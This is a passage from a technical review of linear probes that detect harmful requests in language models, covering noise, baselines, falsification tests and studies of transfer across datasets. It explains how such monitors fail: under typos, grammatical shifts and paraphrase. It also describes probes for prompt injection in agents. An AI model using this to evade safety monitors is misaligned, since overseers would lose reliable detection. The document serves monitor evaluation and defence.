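If D = 4,096, σ² = 1 and L = 16, then with 32 prompts per class the noise has a squared length of 2 × 4,096 / 32 = 256, the same as the true difference. Two estimates of the same direction then have a cosine of about 256 / 512 = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. With 512 prompts per class, the squared length of the noise falls to 16 and the cosine rises to about 256 / 272 = 0.94.

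Classification does not detect this. Along a typical direction estimated from 32 prompts, the classes are still 16 × √0.5 = 11.3 standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is effectively 1.0.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured something similar in real models. Directions extracted from eight stories for each side of a concept pair separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two independently extracted directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The formula gives the same range if L and the noise are chosen to match the eight-story result. Directions from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, somewhat higher than the 0.98 the formula gives for 500 stories.

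A direction fitted to one genre had a median cosine of about 0.92 with the direction fitted to all the others. Much of the shortfall from 1 could be noise, because each genre had only 100 stories per side, and the formula gives a cosine of about 0.95 between a 100-story and a 900-story estimate of the same direction. Directions fitted to stories written by two different models had a cosine of about 0.87. Each model had written 500 stories per side, so noise explains very little of that gap, and the direction did depend on which model wrote the stories. A direction fitted to one model's stories still classified the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

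### Measuring the noise and correcting for it

The highest cosine one can expect is below 1, so researchers need to estimate it. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this by splitting the patients in its dataset in half, extracting the same direction from each half and taking the cosine between the two directions.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, applied this split-half test to sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They chose a layer using ten topics, then split the other 15 into two groups and measured the cosine between the directions computed from each group. They repeated the split 100 times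 and averaged the cosines. They kept all messages on a topic in the same group so that a shared topic could not inflate the agreement.

At the final token, agreement across the four models was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement, a probe at the same layer was still right 62.5% of the time, above the 50% expected from guessing. The weights of logistic regression probes were less repeatable than differences in means. For English in that model, agreement was 0.52 for the probe weights and 0.86 for the differences in means.

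Each half contains only half of the prompts, so split-half agreement understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r_full = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

In the worked example, splitting the 32 prompts per class into two sixteens gives an expected agreement of 1/3, and the formula turns that back into 0.5. The reliabilities can then correct a cosine between two wordings, A and B:

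corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r_A × r_B)

If the directions for orders and stories each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.4 is corrected to 0.8. An observed cosine of 0.5 is corrected to 1.0, so noise could account for the whole difference. The correction can also rule out noise as the explanation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the same formulas to correlations when testing whether irrelevant context disturbs different models' answers to the same questions. Each model's pattern of disturbance was fairly repeatable, with an average split-half correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark, so noise could not explain why the correlations between models were close to zero.

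The corrected cosine is very imprecise when samples are small. In one of the models Said and colleagues tested, the direction from native Hausa writing had a cosine of 0.43 with the direction from human translations of English messages. Correcting for the reliability of both directions raises this to 0.58, but the 95% interval for the uncorrected cosine runs from about 0 to 0.88.

The correction fails if the two estimates share their noise. When Said and colleagues translated Hausa messages into English and back, the new direction in one model had a cosine of 0.889 with the original. Given the reliabilities, the cosine should have been at most 0.814, so the corrected value would be 1.09, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The translated messages had kept the peculiarities of the originals. Any study that paraphrases its own prompts has the same problem, and the cosine between its wordings will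 be too high. A fairer comparison would fit one direction to some requests in the old wording and the other to different requests in the new wording.

Resampling can also overstate how stable a direction is. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers to just 64 sentences for each of six moral themes, such as care and fairness. Reblitz-Richardson then drew 200 new samples from the same sentences, with repeats allowed, and called a direction stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. Because the new samples reuse the original sentences, they share much of the same noise. For a difference in means with equal noise in every dimension, pure noise would give an average cosine of about 0.71, and 0.8 would correspond to a cosine of only about 0.44 between independent samples. These figures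 may not hold exactly for trained probes, but 0.8 is much weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

### What a shared set of harmless texts does

Shared noise can also make different categories look alike. Researchers often subtract the same harmless average from the average for each category. Suppose that neither fraud nor malware differs from the harmless texts at all, so that both directions are pure noise:

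d_fraud = e_fraud − e_harmless

d_malware = e_malware − e_harmless

Each e is the noise in one average. With n texts in every group, each noise term has an expected squared length of Dσ²/n. The two directions share only e_harmless, so their expected dot product is also Dσ²/n. Each direction contains two independent noise terms, so its expected squared length is 2Dσ²/n. The expected cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though the model does not represent the categories at all.

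If every category of n harmful texts is compared with the same m harmless texts, the category directions have a spurious cosine of n / (n + m) with each other. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, this is 0.5. That looks like overwhelming evidence of a common harm component, because two unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of 0 and typically stray from it by only 1/64, or 0.016. Making the harmless set ten times as large as each category lowers the spurious cosine to 0.09, and giving each category its own harmless texts removes it.

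Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect with six largely unrelated concepts, including verb tense and grammaticality. The average cosine between their directions was 0.53 with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences and 0.013 with separate neutral sentences matched to each concept. The match with 0.5 is partly a coincidence, because neutral sentences can also differ from all six concepts in a real way that more data would not remove. The six moral themes had an average cosine of 0.26 with matched sentences, so a shared neutral set can't be the reason for their similarity.

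Comparisons across categories and wordings can contain both kinds of shared noise at once. Researchers usually compare fraud and malware orders with the same harmless orders, which makes the two categories look more alike. Fraud orders and fraud stories often come from the same requests, so the fraud category looks more stable across wordings.

### Why real activations need their own baseline

Real activations don't fit the equal-noise assumption, because some dimensions vary far more than others and related prompts vary together. The formula for the expected cosine is still roughly right if the total variance replaces Dσ², but individual results vary much more around it. If ten of the 4,096 dimensions held half of the variance, the typical cosine between unrelated noise directions would be about 0.16 instead of 0.016. The correlation between related prompts also means that 512 prompts on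 20 topics may provide only as much information as far fewer independent prompts.

Measuring the noise in the model itself is safer. Split-half agreement gives the ceiling for the cosine. To estimate the floor, a researcher can randomly divide harmless texts into two fake categories and a shared baseline, then compute the cosine exactly as for the real categories. Repeating this many times shows how much similarity the procedure produces when the groups have no real difference between them.

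### Control baselines

A classifier that uses only the number of words in a text, or how often each word occurs, shows how much of a probe's success can be matched without the language model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers based on prompt length and on special tokens. It also tested random directions with the same statistics as the trained probes. Wen and colleagues found that an average of 88% of the ten scenes scoring highest on a concept's direction matched the concept, compared with 26% for a random direction.

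Differences in message length can produce a very stable direction that is unrelated to the property under test. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens for Yoruba in one model, they got a sentiment direction with a split-half agreement of 0.94, but it had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction that separated long messages from short ones. They therefore rejected any layer where this overlap was 0.15 or more. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the more similar the vocabulary on the two sides of a concept pair, the more stories it took to get a repeatable direction. Truthfulness versus lying was among the 5% of pairs that needed the most stories in every model.

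In the shuffled-label control, the researcher assigns "harmful" and "harmless" at random and retrains the probe. With 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the probe will still fit its training texts perfectly, but on separate texts the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If one version of a request is in the training set and a paraphrase with the same random label is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the request. A test AUROC well above 0.5 indicates this leak, and keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split prevents it.

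Holding out whole datasets is a harder test than holding out individual texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a probe for malicious prompts on several datasets. Its AUROC was 0.997 on unseen prompts from the same sources, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. With 29 datasets, David and colleagues saw AUROC drop from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 for five kinds of probe, before they added any typos to the text. A probe can therefore pass every paraphrase test within the datasets it was trained on and still depend on features specific to them.

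Setting a cut-off for a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of harmless text. With only 100 harmless examples, a 1% cut-off depends on a single example, and replacing it could change the result considerably. With 10,000, about a hundred lie above the cut-off, so replacing one matters less. Researchers should also report which wording they used to set the cut-off. If they set it on plain requests and keep it for stories, it may flag far more than 1% of harmless stories. If they reset it on harmless stories, false alarms stay at 1%, and any loss in performance shows up as harmful stories the probe misses.

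## What results would count against the claim

Suppose a fraud direction works on orders but fails on stories. A defender of the claim could say that the direction was poorly estimated, that the stories changed the meaning, or that the model represents fraud as a region rather than a single direction. Any of these may be true, but as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody can refute a claim if its defenders redefine the feature after each failure. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which results would count against the claim.

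In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set similar conditions for saying that a model has beliefs. The internal signal must be accurate, agree across rephrasings, work the same way across topics and affect the output. They hold that a model can meet these conditions to different degrees. The same is true of harm directions, so a test needs numerical thresholds. In the table, "much worse" and "near chance" stand in for those thresholds.

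| Version | Prediction | Refutation | Only looks like a refutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | A linear probe separates harmful requests from matched harmless ones it has not seen | Refitted probes stay near chance however many examples they get, yet can read other properties of the same texts | A frozen probe fails, or a refitted one fails with few examples |
| Separable | A probe can tell fraud from other harms by more than its topic | With topic and general harm removed, probes cannot tell fraud from malware | The fraud and malware directions have a high cosine |
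| Stable | One direction works on wordings not used to find it | Even a direction fitted to all the wordings at once does much worse than a separate one for each | Only the cut-off moves, or noise lowers the cosine |
| Used | Changing only the score along the direction changes the reply | Copying in another request's whole activation changes the reply, but changing the direction does not | The intervention fails where even the whole activation has no effect |

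### When a probe fails

A frozen probe can fail completely while the information is still in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a nine-billion-parameter model until it lied to every rival, and fitted a probe for the secret number on ally trials only. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. On ally trials, the secret number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so it was impossible to tell from the fitting data which one the probe had learned.

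A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The number could therefore be decoded from them, although this probe had about twice as many examples and may have detected a stored copy of the number from the prompt.

Testing a probe only on familiar kinds of cases does not show whether it will work on other kinds. Under one prompt, two of Jayabahu's probes classified every unseen ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

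If a probe fails even after being refitted on the new wording, that is stronger evidence against the claim, but only for that kind of probe and that number of examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a sentence's activations contain as much information about a property as the sentence itself. So if a reader can tell that a request is harmful, some sufficiently elaborate probe could detect this from the activations. A testable claim therefore has to limit the kind of probe and the number of examples, as in "readable by a linear probe from 400 examples". A researcher can check that AUROC has stopped rising as the probe gets more examples, and that the same kind of probe can detect something easy, such as whether the text is a story.

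Karlekar and colleagues give two reasons why a direction may not transfer to new wording. The direction may reflect something that merely accompanied harm in the old wording, or the model may encode harm differently in the new one. Only the second counts against a stable direction. Fitting one direction to all the wordings together, then testing it on new requests, helps to distinguish the two. If it does about as well as directions fitted to each wording separately, a shared direction exists and the original fit missed it.

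### Cosines between categories

Two kinds of harmful behaviour can be separable even when their directions have a high cosine. In the earlier toy example, the directions for fraud and malware were (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. Subtracting the second from the first gives a new direction, (1, −1), along which fraud averages 4 − 3 = 1 and malware averages 3 − 4 = −1. If requests of each kind vary little along this direction, a probe can tell fraud from malware almost perfectly.

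A cosine of 0 is equally weak evidence *for* separability. In the toy example with six requests, two perpendicular directions each picked out every harmful request. If one were used as the fraud probe and the other as the malware probe, each would flag both fraud and malware requests. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicular directions need not give independent scores. For example, if points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, a point that scores 1 along one direction must score 0 along every perpendicular direction, so knowing one score can tell you the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that perpendicular directions can also interact inside the model, since removing one refusal direction changed how strongly another appeared.

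### When an intervention works, and when it fails

Steering can change a reply through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both, but the model refuses if it rises. A researcher copies a harmful request's score along the direction (1, 1)/√2 into a harmless request. The harmful activation (2, 0) scores √2 and the harmless one (0, 0) scores 0, so the copy changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model then refuses because the second number has risen, although no real request raises that number.

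Copying the whole activation gives (2, 0), and the model answers as before. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this copy as the reference for every learned direction because it involves no fitting. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the part along (1, 1) raises the second number by 1 and the remaining part lowers it by 1. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation because the remaining part has the opposite effect. In one small model judging film reviews, a direction trained to change the verdict moved it three times as far as the whole activation did. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to their illusion than the activations inside a layer, but the comparison with the whole activation is worth making in both.

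Failed interventions can also be misleading. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break a direction's effect into three factors: how sensitive later layers are to movement along it, how easily the context allows more of the concept, and whether the direction points towards the concept in that context. Low sensitivity cut the effect by 84%, a context that left little room for more of the concept cut it by 95%, and poor alignment with the concept could reverse it. If a model is almost certain to comply, a push towards refusal may do nothing, even if the same direction matters in other contexts. When a researcher removes a direction, another component may also take over its role, though this is less likely if the researcher removes the direction from all later layers too.

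### Rival explanations

Topic is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when testing separability. Suppose a score adds one point for banking and one for harm. A fraudulent bank email gets 2, while a harmless bank email and a request for malware get 1 each. The score separates fraud from the other two even though it measures nothing specific to fraud. Matched pairs help because the harmful and harmless texts share a topic, so subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes most of the topic's effect.

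Grammar and trigger words can separate the two sides of a pair even when the topic is the same, for example if the harmful requests are orders and the harmless ones are questions. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a way to balance individual words across pairs. In one pair, one request is for ways to hold a worker to a debt she can never repay, and the other is for ways to help her out of it. A running count tracked words that appeared mostly on one side, and once a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, it went on a list of words to use on the other side. Balancing words this way is hard to do perfectly, and after corrections "own" was still out of balance by 5,988 pairs, down from 14,815.

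When harmful and harmless texts come from different collections, a probe may be separating them by source rather than by harmfulness. Having the same people write both kinds of text removes this explanation, and testing the probe on texts from a second group of writers can show whether it learned the first group's habits.

In studies of deception, a probe may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers when told to be honest and in 60% when told to lie. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu's formula shows that the instruction matches what the model did in (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75% of cases. A probe could therefore detect the instruction perfectly and still be a poor lie detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. A fair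 test needs cases where the model disobeys the instruction and cases where it lies without one.

Under any of these rival explanations, a probe can look better than it is. Rewording can also make a good probe look bad if it changes the meaning of a text or the model's reply and nobody relabels the texts and replies before scoring the probe.

### From a direction to a region

If no single direction works, a researcher may propose a subspace spanned by several directions, a cone made of their mixtures with positive weights, or a curved region. That can be a real discovery, as it was for the days of the week, but if the region is large enough, no result could count against the proposal. For example, six wordings give six directions, which always fit in a six-dimensional subspace, so the claim that fraud occupies a six-dimensional subspace across those wordings would be true whatever the model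 did.

A seventh wording can test the claim by showing how much of its fraud direction lies inside the six-dimensional subspace spanned by the fraud directions from the first six wordings. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only √(6/4096), or about 0.04, of its length inside such a subspace, so chance would not explain a result of 0.8. General harmfulness might explain it, so if the claim is right, the malware direction from the seventh wording should fit less well.

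Tests that allow curved regions need tighter limits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if the map from activations to concepts can take any form. They matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence. The match was perfect on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from the map's training data, so an ordinary held-out set with familiar names would have missed the problem. Allowing only linear maps may not be enough, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions neuroscientists who consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

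The claim can still be tested if it is weakened from a single direction to a region, provided researchers fix the region's shape and dimension beforehand, use fewer dimensions than wordings, and test it on wordings not used to find it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) treats the ideal concept subspace as one that leaves no information about the concept outside it. Researchers could test how close a proposed region comes to this ideal by removing it and refitting a probe on an unseen wording. If the region is a cone, every positive mixture of its directions should also work.

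### A decisive experiment

One experiment could test all four versions of the claim in one model. It would cover fraud, malware, weapons and harassment, with 300 matched pairs of texts in each category. One pair might be an email that tricks customers into revealing their passwords and one that teaches them not to. Each pair would be written in eight wordings, for a total of 4 × 300 × 2 × 8 = 19,200 texts. The researcher would use orders, questions, stories, business letters and slang for fitting, and hold out French, film dialogue and rough notes. In each category, 200 pairs would be used for fitting and the other 100 for testing, with all wordings of a pair kept in the same set.

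The same writers would produce both texts in every pair. Judges would see one text at a time and label its category and harmfulness, and the researcher would keep a pair only if its labels stayed the same in all eight wordings. The system prompt would stay the same throughout, and the researcher would label the model's replies separately.

The researcher would choose the layer, token and formula in a pilot on other texts, then discard those texts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study with a published plan, notes that exploratory tests had shaped its hypotheses, so its later results were less of a prediction. The thresholds below are examples. The researcher would have to publish the real ones before opening the sealed wordings.

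If the categories are readable, a refitted linear probe should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 in each of the 32 combinations of category and wording, and beat a word-count classifier by at least 0.05. A combination fails if its whole 95% interval lies below 0.90 and adding examples does not improve the AUROC. With 100 test pairs, the interval extends about 0.04 on either side of an AUROC of 0.90, so some results would be inconclusive. If the word-count classifier does as well as the probe, the result neither supports the claim nor counts against it.

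To test separability, the researcher would subtract each harmless text's activation from that of its harmful partner. If the model represented only topic and general harm, these differences would be much the same in every category. The researcher would then fit a classifier to the differences from the five open wordings and test it on the sealed wordings, where guessing would name the right category 25% of the time. Accuracy below 60% would count against separability. So would failing to beat a classifier given only the changes in word counts. Those changes alone might reveal the category, because the edit that makes an email fraudulent uses different words from the edit that makes code malicious.

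The stability test would fit one direction per category to the five open wordings, then freeze it. In each sealed wording, the frozen direction's AUROC should be within 0.10 of that of a probe refitted there on the same number of examples. The direction fails if it trails by more than that when the refitted probe reaches 0.90. Fitting one direction to all eight wordings would then show whether any single direction could have worked. The researcher could also test a region, limited to a two-dimensional subspace taken from the open wordings. A probe refitted inside that subspace should come within 0.10 of the unrestricted probe, and one refitted inside a random two-dimensional subspace should do much worse. A single failure would refute a claim about all wordings, but success in all three sealed wordings would support the claim only for wordings like them.

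To test whether the model uses the frozen direction to refuse, the researcher would take test pairs where the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. Copying the harmless text's whole activation into the harmful request might remove 60 of 100 refusals. Copying only the score along the frozen direction should then remove at least 30, and copying the score along a random direction no more than 6. If the frozen direction's score removes almost none, even when the researcher also deletes the direction from later layers, the claim that the model uses it to refuse these requests has failed. If the score removes 90, more than the whole activation did, some of the effect probably comes from a route the model does not normally use. If copying the whole activation changes nothing, the test is inconclusive at that layer or token.

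## Telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the wording changes

Researchers have run parts of that experiment for harm in general, and two results seem to conflict. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes with near-perfect accuracy on one pair of datasets missed most harmful requests in other datasets. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to one harmful dataset and found that it ranked requests from two others nearly as well. Both studies used AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca, but they trained their probes on different kinds of sentence, which may explain much of the disagreement.

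### Near-perfect probes that failed on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless one using the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen requests from the same two datasets.

They trained the probes on harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then froze the probes and tested them on datasets from other sources: AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, a collection of everyday requests. The table gives the range of results across the seven models.

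| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training sources | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 12–43% | 11–31% | 12–21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 0.4–15% | 0–8% | 5–11% |

Probes did not reliably work better on larger models. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 15.2% of AdvBench requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

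Probes trained on AdvBench itself separate it from Alpaca with about 99% accuracy, so the frozen probe fails here and the refitted one works.

### Removing the harm but keeping the sentence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short runs of words occur in each class. Within a pair of datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart by vocabulary, but the probes may still rely on something else, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy with different cues.

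A second experiment took probes trained on the original requests and tested them on cleaned versions of those requests. GPT-4o made the cleaned versions by replacing the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

The cleaned requests are harmless, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share it classifies as harmless. For one Gemma-3 model, the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an accuracy of 24.4% on cleaned AdvBench requests, which means it still flagged about three quarters of them as harmful. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned requests.

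GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests. Their meaning stayed harmless, but the share that the probes flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes therefore depended heavily on phrasing.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the cleaning instructions specified replacements that sound like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model could easily take a phrase as odd as "lauder clothes" for a misspelling of the original, which would make flagging it less of a mistake. Second, GPT-4o paraphrased only the harmless versions. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probes still detect harm in that phrasing or classify anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless. The latter is realistic because a language model also wrote Alpaca's requests.

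The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe requests in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each request in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench was malicious, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the requests. The probes therefore failed on AdvBench and HarmBench even though the models could recognise such requests as harmful when asked. The distinction may be hard to find at the last token of a request when the model hasn't been asked to make it.

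### A direction that carried over

Llorente-Saguer tested his AdvBench and Alpaca directions on HarmBench and JailbreakBench without refitting them. The harmless texts were other Alpaca requests and the safe part of XSTest. The table gives the average AUROC over his 12 small models.

| Harmful set | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench (used for fitting) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
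| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lowest figure for any one model on an unfamiliar dataset was 0.941, so the ranking carried over well.

His average TPR at 1% FPR, about 0.80, could hide weaker detection on the unfamiliar datasets, because 370 of the 670 harmful test requests came from AdvBench. A direction that caught all 370 would need to catch only 164 of the other 300, or 55%, to reach 0.80 overall. The true share for the unfamiliar datasets could be higher, but the overall figure doesn't guarantee it.

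Two safety classifiers that read the text, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, did better on the same requests, with TPRs of 0.932 and 0.996. Each is a language model with seven or eight billion parameters, trained for this task, so running one takes much more computation than a single projection.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of layer explains little. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca caught 23–33% of AdvBench at the first layer, 32–46% at the middle layer and 34–43% at the last. Using base models instead of chat models also made little difference.

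The choice of metric matters more. Wang and colleagues kept the cut-off from training, but Llorente-Saguer's two measures don't use it, so a shift in scores could make the same probe look much worse in Wang and colleagues' study.

A shifted cut-off cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some probes flagged Dolly's harmless requests more often than harmful requests from other datasets. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 5.4% of Dolly but only 0.4% of AdvBench. Raising the cut-off until it flagged 1% of Dolly could not increase the share of AdvBench it caught, so its TPR at 1% FPR on these two datasets was at most 0.4%, far below anything Llorente-Saguer found. Its AUROC could still have been as high as 0.95, so the two metrics might have differed greatly for this probe too. Of the 14 probes in the study, five flagged Dolly more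 often than AdvBench and nine flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench.

The best explanation for that pattern may be grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and so does most of BeaverTailsEval, while most Alpaca requests are orders. A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless orders can do well just by detecting questions. Suppose its score adds two points for a question and one for harm:

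| Request | Score | Result with a cut-off of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful question (training) | 3 | Caught |
| Harmless order (training) | 0 | Let through |
| Harmful order (AdvBench) | 1 | Missed |
| Harmless question (some of Dolly) | 2 | Wrongly flagged |

This probe classifies its training data perfectly but afterwards scores harmless questions as more harmful than harmful orders. Llorente-Saguer avoided this problem because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mainly of orders, so a probe could not separate them by grammar.

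Grammar may have improved his own test results, however. XSTest's safe requests contain alarming words, so they should be harder to tell from harmful ones than Alpaca's are, yet his directions separated them slightly better. Most XSTest requests are questions, while his harmful test sets consist mainly of orders. A direction that happened to give questions low scores would therefore do better on this test, and he had hardly any harmful questions that could reveal this mistake.

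This is an inference from the datasets, and neither study tested it. A direct test would be to write every request as both a question and an order, train a probe on harmful questions and harmless orders, and test it on harmful orders and harmless questions. If grammar is the cause, this probe should fail badly, and a probe trained on all four kinds should be accurate. If the second probe also failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has no shared harm direction for questions and orders.

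### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. It pairs each type of safe request with unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used this design to check what a probe detects beyond vocabulary. Each probe had to classify a type of safe request that it had not seen in training, together with its unsafe counterpart.

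The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in four base models. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.73. The harmful and harmless requests are mostly questions and use the same alarming words, so this result is better evidence that a probe can detect harm than a high score on AdvBench and Alpaca would be.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was much smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. For the Llama model the difference was only 0.03, which could be noise.

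At the cut-off set in training, the probes for the base models flagged 59–81% of the toxic requests, 29–42% of the harmless but alarming ones and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests. A monitor like this would look excellent if its developer measured false alarms only on everyday requests. Some of the labels may be wrong, since OR-Bench used automated moderation to decide which requests were safe, but labelling errors are unlikely to account for error rates this high.

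Cut-offs also transferred poorly from XSTest to OR-Bench. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because the final probes were trained on all of XSTest and would tend to give its requests more extreme scores than new ones.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after further training changes the model. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from another model, meaning trained on its worked solutions. The direction between the average safe and unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees after this training, but the frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench within the same base model had a much larger effect, lowering AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38–68%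 of the harmless but alarming requests, so a stable AUROC did not guarantee a stable false-alarm rate.

### Small typing errors

The effect of typos is easier to interpret, because a few typing errors leave the request essentially unchanged. About three small errors per message lowered the true positive rate of David and colleagues' probe by 12 points at a 1% false positive rate. They traced the drop to where the probe reads.

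A typo turns the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models. The effect on later tokens fades quickly, to less than 15% of that after about ten tokens. A probe that reads the last token of the message is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end. When asked "What is the capital of Crance?", Llama-3.1-8B replied that the user must have meant France, but the typo still turned the activation by 44 degrees at the token the probe reads.

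On that model, a small neural network applied to the same token still lost 12.5 points, so a more flexible classifier did not help. Training the linear probe on text with random errors cut the drop to 3.7 points without hurting its performance on clean text. This is evidence that a single direction can work reasonably well for both wordings, and that the original probe had missed it.

Another solution was to add a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and apply the probe at the end of it, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded. The system discards the passage before the model replies. A probe trained at that position caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% with them.

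Probes that used all the tokens also handled errors near the end well, losing at most half a point. But when every second word had a typo, they lost between 4 and 17 points, depending on how they combined the tokens. The worst of them gave every token equal weight, so it could not discount the damaged ones, and it did worse than the simple last-token probe, which lost 7 points.

### A harmless command in a suspicious wrapper

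AI agents read web pages, emails and the output of other programs, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them, which is called prompt injection. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a direction that detects such attacks from the change in an agent's activation after it reads something new. They then checked what the direction was measuring in one model, Qwen3-8B.

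| What the agent reads | Average score | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal content | −14.5 | 0% |
| A long harmless narrative | −7.3 | 0% |
| A harmless command in the attack's wrapper | 8.6 | 98% |
| A harmful command in the same wrapper | 21.5 | 100% |

The direction mostly detects planted commands, whether or not they are harmful. It flags 98% of the harmless ones, which may be right for a system meant to catch injections, since an agent should not follow even harmless commands planted by strangers. If the direction is meant to detect harm, however, these flags are false alarms.

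The direction had also passed a rewording test, in which it was fitted to one style of attack wrapper and detected a different style with 96% accuracy. A direction can therefore stay stable when the wording changes and still track the wrong property, if every wording in the test shares that property.

With the wrapper held fixed, harmful and harmless goals were also separable on goals not used in the fitting, with an average score of 0.97 over 13 layers, though the researchers don't name the measure. Separation was 0.89 when the harmless commands had outside effects, as many harmful ones do. Even along the original direction, harmful commands averaged 21.5 and harmless ones 8.6, so a higher cut-off might separate many of them, depending on how much the individual scores vary.

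### Whether more varied training data helps

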